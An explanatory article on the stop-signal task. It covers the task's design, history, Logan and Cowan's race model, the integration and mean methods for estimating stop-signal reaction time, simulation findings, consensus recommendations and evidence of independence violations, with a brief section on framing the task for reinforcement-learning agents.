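# The stop-signal task and its use to test whether artificial agents can cancel an action

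## What the stop-signal task is

The stop-signal task is a laboratory test of how well a person or an animal can cancel an action that is under way. Psychologists developed it with human volunteers, and neuroscientists have since used it with monkeys and rats. Psychiatrists use it to study disorders of impulse control such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A few researchers have also adapted it for artificial agents, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take.

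In the common human version, the subject sits at a screen with two keys. When an arrow appears, the subject presses the left key if it points left or the right key if it points right, as fast as possible. On about a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow or a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and the subject must try not to press. The arrow is the go signal, and the cross or tone is the stop signal. The time from the go signal to the stop signal is the stop-signal delay (SSD), which some papers call the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). A trial with a stop signal is a stop trial, and it ends in either a successful stop (no key press) or a failed stop (a key press despite the signal).

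Subjects can easily spoil this test by waiting. Someone who holds back for half a second after every arrow, to see whether a cross appears, will stop nearly every time without ever cancelling anything. Much of the task's design is meant to discourage this. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019), which more than forty researchers in the field agreed on, recommends putting stop signals on only 25% of trials, so that a fast press is usually correct. It also recommends a broad range of delays, because a subject who can predict when the signal will come can wait for it. Finally, it advises experimenters to tell subjects explicitly not to wait, and to repeat this between blocks of trials along with each subject's average speed.

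Subjects are still tempted to wait for a possible stop signal, because the instructions to respond quickly and to stop when told conflict. *Response inhibition in the stop-signal paradigm* (Verbruggen and Logan, 2008) points out that subjects who expect stop signals respond later on all trials so that they can stop more successfully. This is called proactive slowing.

Most experimenters now adjust the stop-signal delay (SSD) to the subject's performance. After each successful stop, the computer lengthens the SSD, usually by 50 milliseconds, which makes the next stop harder. After each failure, it shortens the SSD by the same amount. The procedure settles at a delay where the subject stops about half the time. Because this happens with both good and poor stoppers, the success rate alone no longer distinguishes them.

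The choice between two keys also matters, because having to tell left from right delays the press and leaves more time for a stop signal to work. If the subject only had to press a single key at any flash of light, the stop signal would have to follow the flash almost at once to have any chance of preventing the press. *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026) reports that healthy young adults make such simple responses in about 200 to 230 milliseconds on average, while activity in the responding muscle typically starts to fall about 160 milliseconds after a stop signal. That leaves a window of about 40 to 70 milliseconds for the signal, so subjects can hardly succeed in stopping without slowing their responses.

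### Cancelling an action and holding one back

The stop-signal task is most similar to the go/no-go task. In both, the subject responds on some trials and keeps still on others, but each go/no-go trial has only one stimulus, which determines whether the subject should respond. For instance, the subject may have to respond to every letter except V. The two tasks differ mainly in timing. According to *Do all inhibitions act alike?* (2017), the no-go sign in a typical go/no-go task appears with the go stimulus or in its place. The stop signal comes later, when the response is already under way. Psychologists therefore use the term action restraint for the go/no-go task (holding back a response that has not started) and action cancellation for the stop-signal task (stopping a response that has begun).

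Verbruggen and Logan also point out that the tasks differ in what subjects can learn. The letter V in the example always means "do not press", so with enough practice subjects may learn to stop from memory when they see it, with little need for deliberate control. In the stop-signal task, the same left-pointing arrow requires a press on one trial and is followed by a stop signal on another, so subjects are less likely to learn such a shortcut.

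It is unclear how far restraint and cancellation are different abilities. Weber and colleagues cite statistical analyses of large batteries of tests in which scores on the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks reflect a single common factor, and brain-imaging work that finds overlapping but distinct patterns of activity. *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition* (2008) describes an experiment in which the same children did a standard stop-signal task and a restraint version of it. Performance on the two correlated significantly among the children without ADHD. The abilities are therefore probably related, but a good go/no-go score is weak evidence that someone can stop a movement partway through.

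In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (2020), ten people performed the stop-signal task while electrodes recorded electrical activity in the muscles of the fingers they pressed with. On 53% of the successful stops, the muscle became active, with a peak about half as high as on trials with a key press, and then fell silent before the key went down. On the other successful stops, the electrodes detected no muscle activity. The finger's response was therefore "already under way" in only about half of the successful stops. In the rest, the subject may have halted the response at an earlier stage, between seeing the arrow and moving, or may never have started it.

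### Origins

The earliest experiment that historians of the task usually cite is from 1948, when the British psychologist Margaret Vince asked people to follow the jumps of a horizontal line with a pointer. On some trials the line jumped one way and then, 50 to 1,600 milliseconds later, back the other way, so at short intervals people had to abandon one movement and make its opposite. Kleinsorge (2021), in *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology*, reports that when the second jump came within 500 milliseconds of the first, people responded to it later than their normal speed would predict. Vince concluded that the system linking perception to movement is briefly unreceptive after a first stimulus, but she did not treat stopping as a process in its own right.

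The terms "go signal" and "stop signal" appear in *Use of a Delayed Signal to Stop a Visual Reaction-Time Response* (Lappin and Eriksen, 1966). In the experiment, five male students watched two small lamps an inch apart. One lamp, the go signal, lit on every trial, and the student had to respond to it. On a third of trials the other lamp, the stop signal, also lit, and the student had to withhold the response. In three conditions, half of the stop signals in each block came with the go signal and half came 12, 33 or 63 milliseconds later, depending on the condition. In a fourth condition, all of the stop signals came with the go signal. The students had to respond as fast as they could while still stopping on about 75% of stop-signal trials.

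| Delay of the stop signal | Delayed signals: share of successful stops | Simultaneous signals in the same blocks: share of successful stops | Mean response time on go trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 72% | 73% | 240 ms |
| 12 ms | 60% | 80% | 241 ms |
| 33 ms | 47% | 92% | 271 ms |
| 63 ms | 42% | 96% | 291 ms |

A delay of a few hundredths of a second cut the success rate from 72% to 42%. To keep their overall rate near the target, the students slowed down by an average of 51 milliseconds between the first condition and the last, and they then stopped almost perfectly whenever the two lamps lit together. If they had kept to their original speed, the drop in the delayed column would presumably have been steeper. Proactive slowing was present in the data from the start, in this case because the instructions nearly told the students to slow down.

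Lappin and Eriksen also measured how much extra time a student needed to use a later signal. For each condition they found a critical response time. Students usually failed to stop responses faster than this and usually succeeded in stopping slower ones. They estimated it from the go trials, so if a student failed to stop on 40% of the delayed signals, the critical time was the 40th percentile of go response times. Delays of 12, 33 and 63 milliseconds raised it by 17, 53 and 77 milliseconds. When the stop signal came later, a response therefore had to be later by about the same amount, or slightly more, for the student to stop it. The standard method for calculating stopping time is still based on finding this percentile of go response times.

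In *The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time*, Osman, Kornblum and Meyer (1986) trace the explicit idea of a race to a 1973 paper by Ollman, who used Lappin and Eriksen's procedure and explained its results as a contest between a process that produces the response and another that prevents it. Osman and colleagues call the procedure "countermanding" because the second signal revokes an order given by the first. The name is still used, especially in work on eye movements.

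Gordon Logan and William Cowan gave the task its modern form in 1984. In the experiment that Kleinsorge describes, subjects sorted four letters using two keys, with two letters assigned to each. On 25% of trials, a tone signaled them to stop, after a delay of 50 to 500 milliseconds. Logan and Cowan also introduced a general mathematical theory, the race model, in which a go process and a stop process run independently and whichever finishes first determines whether the subject responds.

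### Why a successful stop leaves nothing to time

Experimenters need a theory of this sort because they cannot directly observe how long stopping takes. On a go trial, they measure the time from the appearance of the arrow to the key press. A failed stop also ends in a key press, but its timing reflects the response rather than the attempt to stop. A successful stop produces no key press, so there is no event to mark when stopping finished.

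Suppose the cross appears 250 milliseconds after the arrow and no press follows. If the experimenter knew that the press would have come at 450 milliseconds, they could conclude that the subject needed less than 200 milliseconds to stop. But people's response times vary considerably from trial to trial, so nobody can say when the press would have come. Weber and colleagues also note that some apparent stops are lapses of attention in which the subject never began to respond to the arrow. Muscle recordings help only on trials where the muscle has started to act, because the experimenter can then see when the activity begins to fall.

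Counting successful stops is not enough to measure how fast a subject stops. According to Verbruggen and Logan, the chance that a subject presses despite the signal depends mainly on the stop-signal delay, the speed of going and the speed of stopping. A subject who stops more often than another at the same delay may therefore be quicker to stop or merely slower to press. To separate the two, researchers use a model that infers from many trials how fast stopping must have been to produce the observed mixture of presses and successful stops. The result is the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), the estimated time from the stop signal to the completion of the unseen stopping process.

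### The task in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of examples of correct answers. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a screen or a few numbers, and chooses one of the available actions. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number the designer has assigned to what just happened. An episode is a sequence of steps with a beginning and an end, such as a single game.

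The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, often written π(a | o), the probability of taking action *a* after observation *o*. (Many agents can also draw on a memory of earlier observations.) A good policy is one that collects a lot of reward over the whole episode, so the quantity that counts is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, delaying a reward by fifty steps reduces its contribution to the return to about 60% of what it would have been. The value of a situation is the average return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. During training, a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more return than expected become more likely and those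 that brought less become less likely.

In these terms, one trial of the stop-signal task is one episode. The go signal is a change in the observation, the stop signal is another change some steps later, and the number of steps between them is the stop-signal delay. The agent has at least two actions, to press and to do nothing. The reward takes the place of the experimenter's spoken instructions. It might be 1 for a correct press before the deadline on a go trial, 1 for reaching the end of a stop trial without a press, and 0 for anything else. With stop signals on a quarter of trials and no discounting, a policy of always pressing at once earns 0.75 per trial on average. A policy of waiting until the last possible stop signal has passed earns the full 1, provided the deadline leaves room for it. People use this waiting strategy too, but the designer can't simply ask an agent not to, and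 so has to make waiting earn less through discounting, a small penalty for every step or a tight deadline. The agent can cancel a press only if the press takes several steps, like a movement towards a key that can be broken off, or if some steps pass between the choice and its effect, during which the agent can take the choice back. If the press takes effect in the same step as the choice, no press is ever under way when the stop signal arrives, and an agent that then does nothing has shown restraint rather than cancelled an action.

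## The race model and how stopping time is calculated

In Logan and Cowan's race model, the go signal starts a go process that ends in a press, and the stop signal starts a stop process that cancels the press if it finishes first. An experimenter can use the model to calculate the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) from the go time (the time between the arrow and the press on each go trial), the stop-signal delay (SSD) and the share of stop trials on which the subject pressed.

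Ollman's 1973 race model assumed specific shapes for the two distributions of finishing times: a bell curve for going and an exponential curve for stopping. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) reports that the data did not support these shapes. Logan and Cowan did not specify the shapes, so their results hold for any distribution of go times. Because their model is so general, it gives the duration of stopping but does not explain how the subject stops, so a long SSRT does not show whether the subject was slow to notice the signal, to decide or to suppress the movement.

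### From go times to the probability of responding

Suppose a subject always needs 260 milliseconds to stop, and the stop signal comes 220 milliseconds after the arrow. The stop process then finishes 480 milliseconds after the arrow. A press due at 450 milliseconds still happens, and a press due at 500 milliseconds does not. The chance of a failed stop is therefore the share of go times shorter than 480 milliseconds. In general:

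P(respond | SSD) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = SSD + SSRT

Here f(t) is the distribution of the subject's go times, a curve that is high where go times are common. The probability of responding is the area under this curve to the left of SSD + SSRT, and the probability of a successful stop is the area to the right.

The table below applies the formula to an invented subject with an SSRT of 260 milliseconds. The subject's go times follow a bell curve with a mean of 490 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 80, so about two-thirds of them lie between 410 and 570 milliseconds.

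| Stop-signal delay | Time from go signal to end of stopping | Predicted share of failed stops | Predicted mean time of failed stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 360 ms | 5% | 326 ms |
| 150 ms | 410 ms | 16% | 368 ms |
| 200 ms | 460 ms | 35% | 406 ms |
| 250 ms | 510 ms | 60% | 438 ms |
| 300 ms | 560 ms | 81% | 463 ms |
| 350 ms | 610 ms | 93% | 479 ms |

A subject's inhibition function is the share of failed stops at each signal delay. It must rise with delay, because a later signal makes the cut-off later and more of the go times fall before it. The share goes from zero at delays short enough that the subject always stops to one at delays so long that the subject never does.

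The last column shows the model's other main prediction, that failed stops are faster on average than ordinary go responses. Failed stops include only the presses that finish before the stop process, whereas go trials include slower presses too. As the delay grows, more of the slow presses finish in time, and the average failed-stop time rises towards the ordinary 490 milliseconds. Matzke and colleagues list many experiments in which failed stops were faster, but Bissett (2014), in *Evaluating the Independent Race Model for the Stop Signal Paradigm*, reports that the model fails at short delays.

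The formula also shows how much the speed of going alone can change the failure rate. At a delay of 250 milliseconds, the invented subject fails to stop 60% of the time. That rate would drop to 35% if all the subject's presses came 50 milliseconds later, or if the presses stayed the same and stopping became 50 milliseconds faster. Either change shifts the whole inhibition function 50 milliseconds to the right, so a researcher can tell them apart only from the go times. More variable go times flatten the curve. With a standard deviation of 160 milliseconds, the failure rate would rise only from 31% to 67% between delays of 150 and 300 milliseconds, compared with 16% to 81% in the table.

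Researchers have used these relationships to check whether two groups really differ in stopping. They first replot each group's inhibition function against mean go time minus SSD. If the curves coincide, the groups differed only in how fast they responded. If the curves coincide only after the researchers also subtract each group's SSRT and divide by the standard deviation of its go times, the groups differed in stopping speed as well. If the curves still do not coincide, the cause may be a more variable stop process or one that sometimes fails to start. Matzke and colleagues caution that researchers judge the alignment by eye and often cannot tell which of these causes is responsible.

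### What the model assumes

The calculation uses go times from go trials in place of the go times that can't be observed on stop trials. This is valid only if the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal comes, an assumption called context independence. The assumption would fail if, for example, the appearance of the cross distracted the subject from the arrow and delayed the press. The experimenter would then not know which distribution to measure the area under, because the slower go times on stop trials are never observed.

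Stochastic independence is the assumption that, on any single trial, the speed of the go process carries no information about the speed of the stop process. It would fail if a moment of alertness made a subject quick at both. The assumption matters once SSRT varies from trial to trial, as it surely does. Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, give the formula for this case:

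P(respond | SSD) = ∫ f(t) [1 − S(t − SSD)] dt, over all t

S(x) is the probability that stopping takes less than x milliseconds, so the bracket is the probability that the stop process is still running at time t. For each possible go time, the formula multiplies how common that time is by the chance that the press is not stopped, then adds up the results. This multiplication assumes that go and stop times are stochastically independent. If quick presses tended to occur on the same trials as quick stops, the bracket would need a different S for each go time, which the experimenter cannot measure.

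The simplest version of the model also treats SSRT as constant. Nobody believes this literally, but it makes the bracket 1 before a single cut-off and 0 after it, which brings back the area formula and lets the experimenter read SSRT directly from a list of go times. Under this assumption, SSRT estimates are shorter at long delays than at short ones. Matzke and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in SSRT. At a long delay, stopping succeeds mostly on trials with an unusually quick stop process, so the estimate falls below the subject's average.

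The two independence assumptions allow the same factor to affect both going and stopping. A harder go task, for example, might slow both on average without making the two processes depend on each other within a trial. Logan and colleagues had six people choose between two, four or six responses. In the best-fitting model, extra alternatives slowed the go process and left the stop process unchanged. Other experiments, in which subjects had to ignore conflicting information during the go task, have found effects on both processes.

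The standard calculation also leaves out any ballistic stage, the final part of the movement that the subject can no longer cancel. Logan and Cowan allowed for one in their full model, but experiments suggest it is very brief.

Matzke and colleagues cite 2003 simulations by Band, van der Molen and Logan in which minor violations of independence had little effect on SSRT estimates, as long as the estimates came from delays at which the subject failed to stop about half the time. This is a good reason to collect most of the data at such delays.

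### How the staircase finds the right delay

Researchers call the usual adjustment of the delay, 50 milliseconds up after a successful stop and 50 down after a failed one, a staircase or tracking. If *p* is the probability of a failed stop at the current delay, the average change after a stop trial is

50 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 50 × (1 − 2p) milliseconds

The result is positive when *p* is below one half, negative when it is above, and zero at exactly one half. For the invented subject, the delay tends to grow by about 15 milliseconds per stop trial when it is at 200 milliseconds and to shrink by about 10 when it is at 250. It therefore stays near 230 milliseconds, where the stop process would finish at the subject's average go time.

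The delay keeps changing throughout the experiment, which makes the stop signal hard to predict. For this reason, Matzke and colleagues advise against staircases whose steps shrink until the delay settles on one value. Verbruggen and colleagues warn in their consensus guide that with steps of 16 milliseconds, a short experiment may end before the staircase reaches the right range of delays, while very large steps are too coarse. They also recommend shortening the delay after every press on a stop trial, including presses of the wrong key and presses made before the stop signal appeared.

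A staircase saves a lot of time because it requires fewer trials. For experiments with a fixed set of delays, Band and colleagues advised at least 900 go trials, and 60 stop trials on five different delays. With a staircase, Matzke and colleagues consider 120 to 150 go trials and 40 to 50 stop trials enough.

### The integration method

The integration method uses the area formula in reverse. The experimenter knows the area, which is the share of failed stops, and finds the time below which that share of the go distribution falls. Suppose a subject completed 200 go trials and pressed on 45% of the stop trials, with a mean stop-signal delay of 220 milliseconds.

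1. Sort the 200 go times from fastest to slowest.
2. Multiply the number of go times by the share of failed stops: 200 × 0.45 = 90.
3. Take the 90th fastest go time, which is the 45th percentile. Say it is 480 milliseconds. This is the estimated moment, counted from the arrow, at which stopping finished.
4. Subtract the mean stop-signal delay: 480 − 220 = 260 milliseconds. This is the SSRT.

The reasoning behind the third step is that if the same stop process had run on the go trials, it would have let the 90 fastest presses through and cancelled the other 110. The failure rate is seldom exactly 50% in a session of ordinary length, but the method doesn't require it to be.

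A subject who overlooks one arrow in ten on go trials will presumably also overlook one in ten on stop trials, and the experimenter will count those stop trials as successful stops. If the experimenter dropped the 20 go trials without a press, 180 go times would remain and the calculation would pick the 81st fastest (180 × 0.45) instead of the 90th. The 81st is shorter, so the SSRT would be too short. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping missed go trials in the list with the maximum response time. They also keep go trials with a wrong key press, because a wrong press on a stop trial counts as a failed stop too.

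Researchers who use fixed delays instead of a staircase calculate stopping time separately at each delay and average the results. They have to leave out delays at which the subject always or never stopped. If the subject always stopped, for instance, the stop process could have finished at any moment before the fastest go time, and researchers cannot estimate its finishing time more precisely from the data.

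### The mean method and its errors

For a long time most researchers used a simpler calculation, which subtracts the mean stop-signal delay from the mean go time. It has a respectable derivation. Write G for the duration of the go process and S for that of the stop process. The subject presses when G is less than SSD + S, which is the same as saying that G − S is less than SSD. The inhibition function is therefore the cumulative distribution of the difference G − S, and its mean is the mean of G minus the mean of S. Rearranged:

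mean SSRT = mean go time − mean of the inhibition function

This holds whether or not SSRT is constant. If stochastic independence also holds, the variance of the inhibition function equals the variance of the go times plus the variance of SSRT, so researchers can in principle estimate how much a subject's SSRT varies.

The problem arises because researchers rarely measure the mean of the inhibition function, which would require good data at very short and very long delays. They use the average delay from the staircase instead, but the staircase settles where half of the stops fail, which is the median. The invented subject has a symmetrical bell curve, so the mean and median are the same, and the method would be accurate if the failure rate were exactly 50%. At the 45% failure rate in the worked example, the method gives 490 − 220 = 270 milliseconds, which is 10 milliseconds too long.

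Real go times are skewed. Nearly everyone produces a few very slow presses, which pull the mean above the median. If a subject's attention wanders and the slowest tenth of the presses come 500 milliseconds later, the mean go time rises by 50 milliseconds. The staircase's stop-signal delay hardly changes, since the subject would have stopped nearly all of those slow presses anyway. The mean method therefore adds 50 milliseconds to the SSRT, although the subject's stopping has not changed. The integration method gives the same SSRT as before, because the 45th percentile is the same.

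Verbruggen, Chambers and Logan (2013), in *Fictitious Inhibitory Differences*, measured the size of this error by simulation. They simulated the race for artificial subjects whose true SSRT they set at around 210 milliseconds, then applied the estimation methods to the resulting presses and stops. Each subject completed four blocks of 60 trials, with stop signals on 25% of trials. The go times came from an ex-Gaussian distribution, in which each value is the sum of a random number from a bell curve and one from an exponential curve. Its parameters are the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the bell curve and the mean (τ) of the exponential part, which produces the long tail of slow responses. In a first set of 900 subjects with various values of σ and τ, the mean method overestimated SSRT by 23 milliseconds on average, while the integration method underestimated it by 6 milliseconds.

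In a second set, some of the subjects slowed steadily over the session, as real subjects do when they try to stop more often than the staircase allows. The table shows the average error in SSRT for three degrees of slowing, with slowing measured by how much μ had risen by the last trial.

| Value of μ at the end of the session | Mean method | Integration method, whole session | Integration method, block by block |
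|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | +26 ms | −5 ms | −3 ms |
| 1.5 times the start | +40 ms | −1 ms | −1 ms |
| 2.5 times the start | +63 ms | −14 ms | −2 ms |

The integration method is also inaccurate when slowing is severe, because the staircase lags behind a subject who keeps getting slower. Calculating SSRT separately for each block and averaging the results corrects this, since the slowing is small within a block. Verbruggen, Chambers and Logan suggest blocks of about 40 to 80 trials. Shorter blocks give noisy estimates, and the error returns in longer ones.

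This error can create false differences between groups, because the length of the tail differs between the groups that researchers most want to compare. Verbruggen, Chambers and Logan compared 20 simulated subjects with a τ of 150 milliseconds and 20 with a τ of 250. The true SSRTs of the two groups were practically equal, at 208 and 206 milliseconds. The mean method estimated them at 229 and 260, a statistically significant difference of 31 milliseconds, while the integration method estimated them at 200 and 204. The values of τ were realistic, since a study they cite had estimated a τ of about 162 milliseconds for children without ADHD and 251 for children with it. Some of the slower stopping reported in ADHD could therefore be an artefact of slow or inattentive responses on go trials. The simulation doesn't show how much, because it assumed that both groups stopped equally fast, which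 may not be true of real children with and without ADHD.

Slowing can also create a false correlation between how much people slow and their SSRTs. When simulated subjects slowed to different degrees and their response-time distributions had short tails, the whole-session integration method produced lower SSRTs for those who slowed more, with a correlation of −0.45. Slowing and stopping ability were unrelated in the simulation, and the correlation disappeared when SSRT was calculated block by block. A researcher who found the same correlation in real data might wrongly conclude that cautious people are better at stopping.

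Verbruggen, Chambers and Logan concluded that researchers should abandon the mean method. Two of them later wrote a chapter with Matzke that allows it with caution, if researchers check their go times for skew. The integration method takes only a few more lines of code, so there seems to be little reason to risk using the mean method.

### The consensus recommendations

The consensus guide of 2019 turned this experience into twelve recommendations. Besides stop signals on 25% of trials and a staircase for the delay, these have the most bearing on the calculation:

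| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Go task | A choice between two keys, neither very easy nor very hard |
| Stop signal | Easy to notice, but no tone above 80 decibels, which might startle the subject |
| Amount of data | At least 50 stop trials per subject for comparisons between groups |
| Check on the race model | No SSRT for a subject whose failed stops are slower on average than the go responses |
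| Check on the staircase | No SSRT for a subject who fails on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials |
| Calculation | The integration method, with the maximum response time in place of missed go responses |

Verbruggen and colleagues used a larger simulation, with 100,000 artificial subjects, as the basis for their recommendations on how much data to collect and how to calculate stopping time. They simulated 1,000 subjects for each combination of tail length (τ from 1 to 200 milliseconds), share of missed go responses (0 to 20%) and number of trials (100 to 800, a quarter of them stop trials). With only 25 stop trials, the estimates were rarely reliable. With 50, they could be good enough for comparing group averages if subjects missed few go signals and the tail was not too long. A session with 50 stop trials takes seven to ten minutes.

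Over all combinations, the estimated SSRTs correlated with the true ones at 0.57 for the recommended method, 0.53 for the mean method, and 0.51 for an integration method that dropped the missed go trials. The recommended method did slightly better than the others, but 0.57 is a modest correlation for a simulation in which every assumption of the race model was true. This is partly because the simulation included very short sessions and very inattentive subjects, and the true SSRTs differed so little between subjects that small errors could change their order. Still, the guide warns that 50 stop trials may not be enough to diagnose an individual or to correlate SSRT with a personality trait.

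When a subject's failed stops are slower than their go responses, researchers usually take this as a sign that the race model does not apply to that subject. In the simulation, the model applied to every subject, but some of those with few trials still had slower failed stops by chance. The check was still useful, because in the short sessions where this happened most, the recommended method underestimated SSRT by an average of 36 milliseconds for these subjects and 6 milliseconds for the others. A subject with slower failed stops in a short session may therefore fit the race model, but the SSRT is untrustworthy either way.

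Verbruggen and colleagues also simulated how many subjects an experiment needs to detect a 15-millisecond difference in SSRT between two groups. If researchers could measure SSRT without error, about 58 subjects per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more subjects when SSRT is estimated, and more still if the group with slower stopping also has slower, more skewed go times and misses more go signals, as patient groups often do. The integration method underestimates SSRT somewhat when go times are skewed, which reduces the measured difference between the groups.

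### Estimating the whole distribution of stopping times

The integration and mean methods yield one number per subject. Two people can have the same average SSRT of 260 milliseconds even if one always takes about that long and the other is usually faster but occasionally very slow. Researchers need the distribution of SSRT to distinguish them.

In 1990, Colonius and, separately, de Jong and colleagues found a way to estimate the distribution of SSRTs without assuming its shape. They compared how often presses with a given reaction time occur on stop trials and on go trials. Suppose the stop-signal delay is 220 milliseconds and presses at around 450 milliseconds are half as common on stop trials as on go trials. Then the stop process must have finished by 450 milliseconds on half of the stop trials, so half of the SSRTs are shorter than 230 milliseconds. Repeating this for every reaction time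 would give the whole distribution. In practice, there are far too few presses at any given reaction time, particularly among the slow ones, and Matzke and colleagues report that nobody had used the method on real data.

The workable alternative is to assume a shape. Matzke, Love and colleagues (2013), in *Release the BEESTS*, present software for a method in which both go times and SSRTs follow ex-Gaussian distributions. This leaves six numbers to estimate, a μ, a σ and a τ for going and another three for stopping. For any choice of the six, the race model gives the probability of everything that happened in the experiment:

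- a press at time t on a go trial: f(t)
- a failed stop with a press at time t: f(t) × [1 − S(t − SSD)]
- a successful stop: ∫ [1 − F(t)] s(t − SSD) dt, over all t

F(t) is the probability that a go time is shorter than t, s is the distribution of SSRT, and S is its cumulative form. The second line is the probability that the go process finished at t while the stop process was still running. We can't observe when the stop process finished on a successful stop, so the third line adds up the probabilities for every possible finishing time, given that the go process had not yet finished by then. *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, by Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2017), describes the same idea as censoring. The failed stops are a sample of go times from which the stop process has removed the slow ones, with a cut-off that changes from trial to trial.

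Multiplying these probabilities over all trials measures how well a set of six parameter values fits the data. Matzke and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which combines this fit with a prior, meaning which values were plausible before the experiment. The computer then samples sets of values in proportion to their plausibility, using a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. This gives a range of credible values for each parameter. In the hierarchical version, the computer analyses all the subjects together and pulls extreme estimates towards the group, because an extreme value based on few trials is probably noise.

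The method needs about 250 stop trials for a subject analysed alone, or about 25 subjects with 100 stop trials each in the hierarchical version. Both require more trials per subject than the consensus guide's 50, but the method can reveal effects that an average hides. Chevalier and colleagues used it in 2014 to study children who had practised stopping. Practice lowered the μ of their SSRTs and raised the τ, so most stops became faster while the slow tail grew longer. Since the mean of an ex-Gaussian is μ + τ, the two changes partly cancel in the average.

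These estimates depend on the same independence assumptions as the simpler ones, and also on the assumed shape of the distributions. Matzke and colleagues chose the ex-Gaussian because it is easy to compute with and usually resembles the distribution of real response times, but they warn against interpreting μ and τ as two separate mental steps. As of 2018, nobody had tested how well the method works when independence fails. Later versions also estimate how often the stop process never starts, because ignoring these failures makes SSRT look longer than it is.

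All of these methods treat a subject's stop trials as interchangeable. In *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions*, Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues (2021) separated them by the type of trial that came before. Using data from 44 people aged 6 to 19, they estimated one SSRT distribution for stop trials that followed a go trial and another for those that followed a stop trial, then mixed the two in proportion to their frequency. The mixture had a longer average SSRT, a wider spread and a longer tail than the single distribution that the standard method gave for the same people. The previous trial may well matter, since subjects tend to slow down after a stop signal. But each participant had only 24 stop trials, split between the two distributions, and Soltanifar and colleagues analysed each participant separately, with priors that allowed every parameter to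 be anywhere between 10 and 2,000 milliseconds. With about a tenth of the recommended data, some of the extra length and spread could come from the estimation itself.

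## What human studies show that SSRT measures

In *Non-decision time*, Statham, Schmid and colleagues (2026) found more than 8,500 publications on stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). Psychologists and psychiatrists usually interpret a long SSRT as a sign of weak inhibitory control, but Weber and colleagues describe SSRT as an indirect estimate of an abstract process, not the speed of a specific biological mechanism. Human experiments suggest that other factors also affect it. The stop signal can disturb the response itself, subjects sometimes fail to react to the signal at all, and some people's eyes, nerves and muscles are slower than others'.

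### Slow responses at short delays

The race model assumes that the stop signal leaves the go process unchanged (context independence). If this is true, failed stops should be faster on average than responses on go trials, and fastest at short delays.

*Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested the race model's two independence assumptions on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. It compared the reaction time on each failed stop with that on the go trial just before it, so that gradual slowing over the session would affect both about equally. At stop-signal delays below 200 milliseconds, failed stops were slower on average than go responses, which cannot happen in the race model if both assumptions hold. Few stops fail at short delays, so the effect was statistically significant in only 6 of the 25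 conditions individually, but it was significant across all conditions together. It appeared with both tones and visual signals, and in both fast and slow subjects.

Stop-signal delays of 200 milliseconds or less are common. They occurred on 53% of stop trials when a staircase set the delay.

Bissett and colleagues considered two kinds of explanation. One is that short delays are special, for instance because two signals that arrive almost together blur into one event or compete for attention. An experimenter could then discard the short delays and trust the rest. The other is that the stop process varies in strength at every delay. A weak stop would slow the press without preventing it, especially at short delays, where it has more time to act on the press. Every stop trial would then be suspect, and discarding some of them would not help. Preliminary simulations with hand-picked parameters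 reproduced the pattern in both ways, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

When Bissett and colleagues left out delays under 200 milliseconds, SSRT became significantly shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. This is weaker evidence of distortion than it looks, because SSRT estimates are shorter at long delays if stopping time varies from trial to trial. Their reanalysis of an online experiment is stronger evidence. SSRT was shorter when stop signals appeared on 40% of trials than when they appeared on 20%, as if people stopped faster when they expected to have to. But the difference appeared only in people whose delays averaged less than 300 milliseconds, so it may have been an artefact.

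*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* disputes this example with a new experiment. SSRT was again shorter when stop signals were frequent, but four checks, including the one that Bissett and colleagues used, found no violation of context independence. The go task was very simple, with arrows on the screen and matching arrow keys, which may explain why the checks found no violation. A later experiment, reported in *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, is consistent with this explanation. In it, 32 people compared numbers at five levels of difficulty. Failed stops were 62 milliseconds faster than go responses at the easiest level, but only 21 milliseconds faster at the hardest, where the difference was not significant.

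Another reply is that the slow failed stops are real but result from a violation of the other independence assumption, that the durations of going and stopping are unrelated within a trial. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* shows that if they are related, failed stops can be slower than go responses even when the stop signal does not affect the go process. If only this assumption fails, the average SSRT is still the mean go time minus the mean of the inhibition function, and a researcher with enough data at all delays could calculate it. If context independence fails, the go times on stop trials are unknown and no standard method works.

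Avoiding short delays causes problems too. Dropping delays of 150 milliseconds or less would have removed 40% of the stop trials that Bissett and colleagues analysed. A staircase also gives short delays to people who respond fast and stop slowly, so excluding these people would leave a sample of unusually good stoppers. If an experimenter uses only long delays, fast subjects will find that they can hardly ever stop, and may start to wait before responding.

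### The dispute over the ABCD study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study follows nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten and has them do the stop-signal task in a brain scanner. In this version, the stop signal is an upward arrow that replaces the left or right arrow. In *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, Bissett, Hagen and colleagues (2021) examined the task's program and the results of 8,464 children and listed eight faults.

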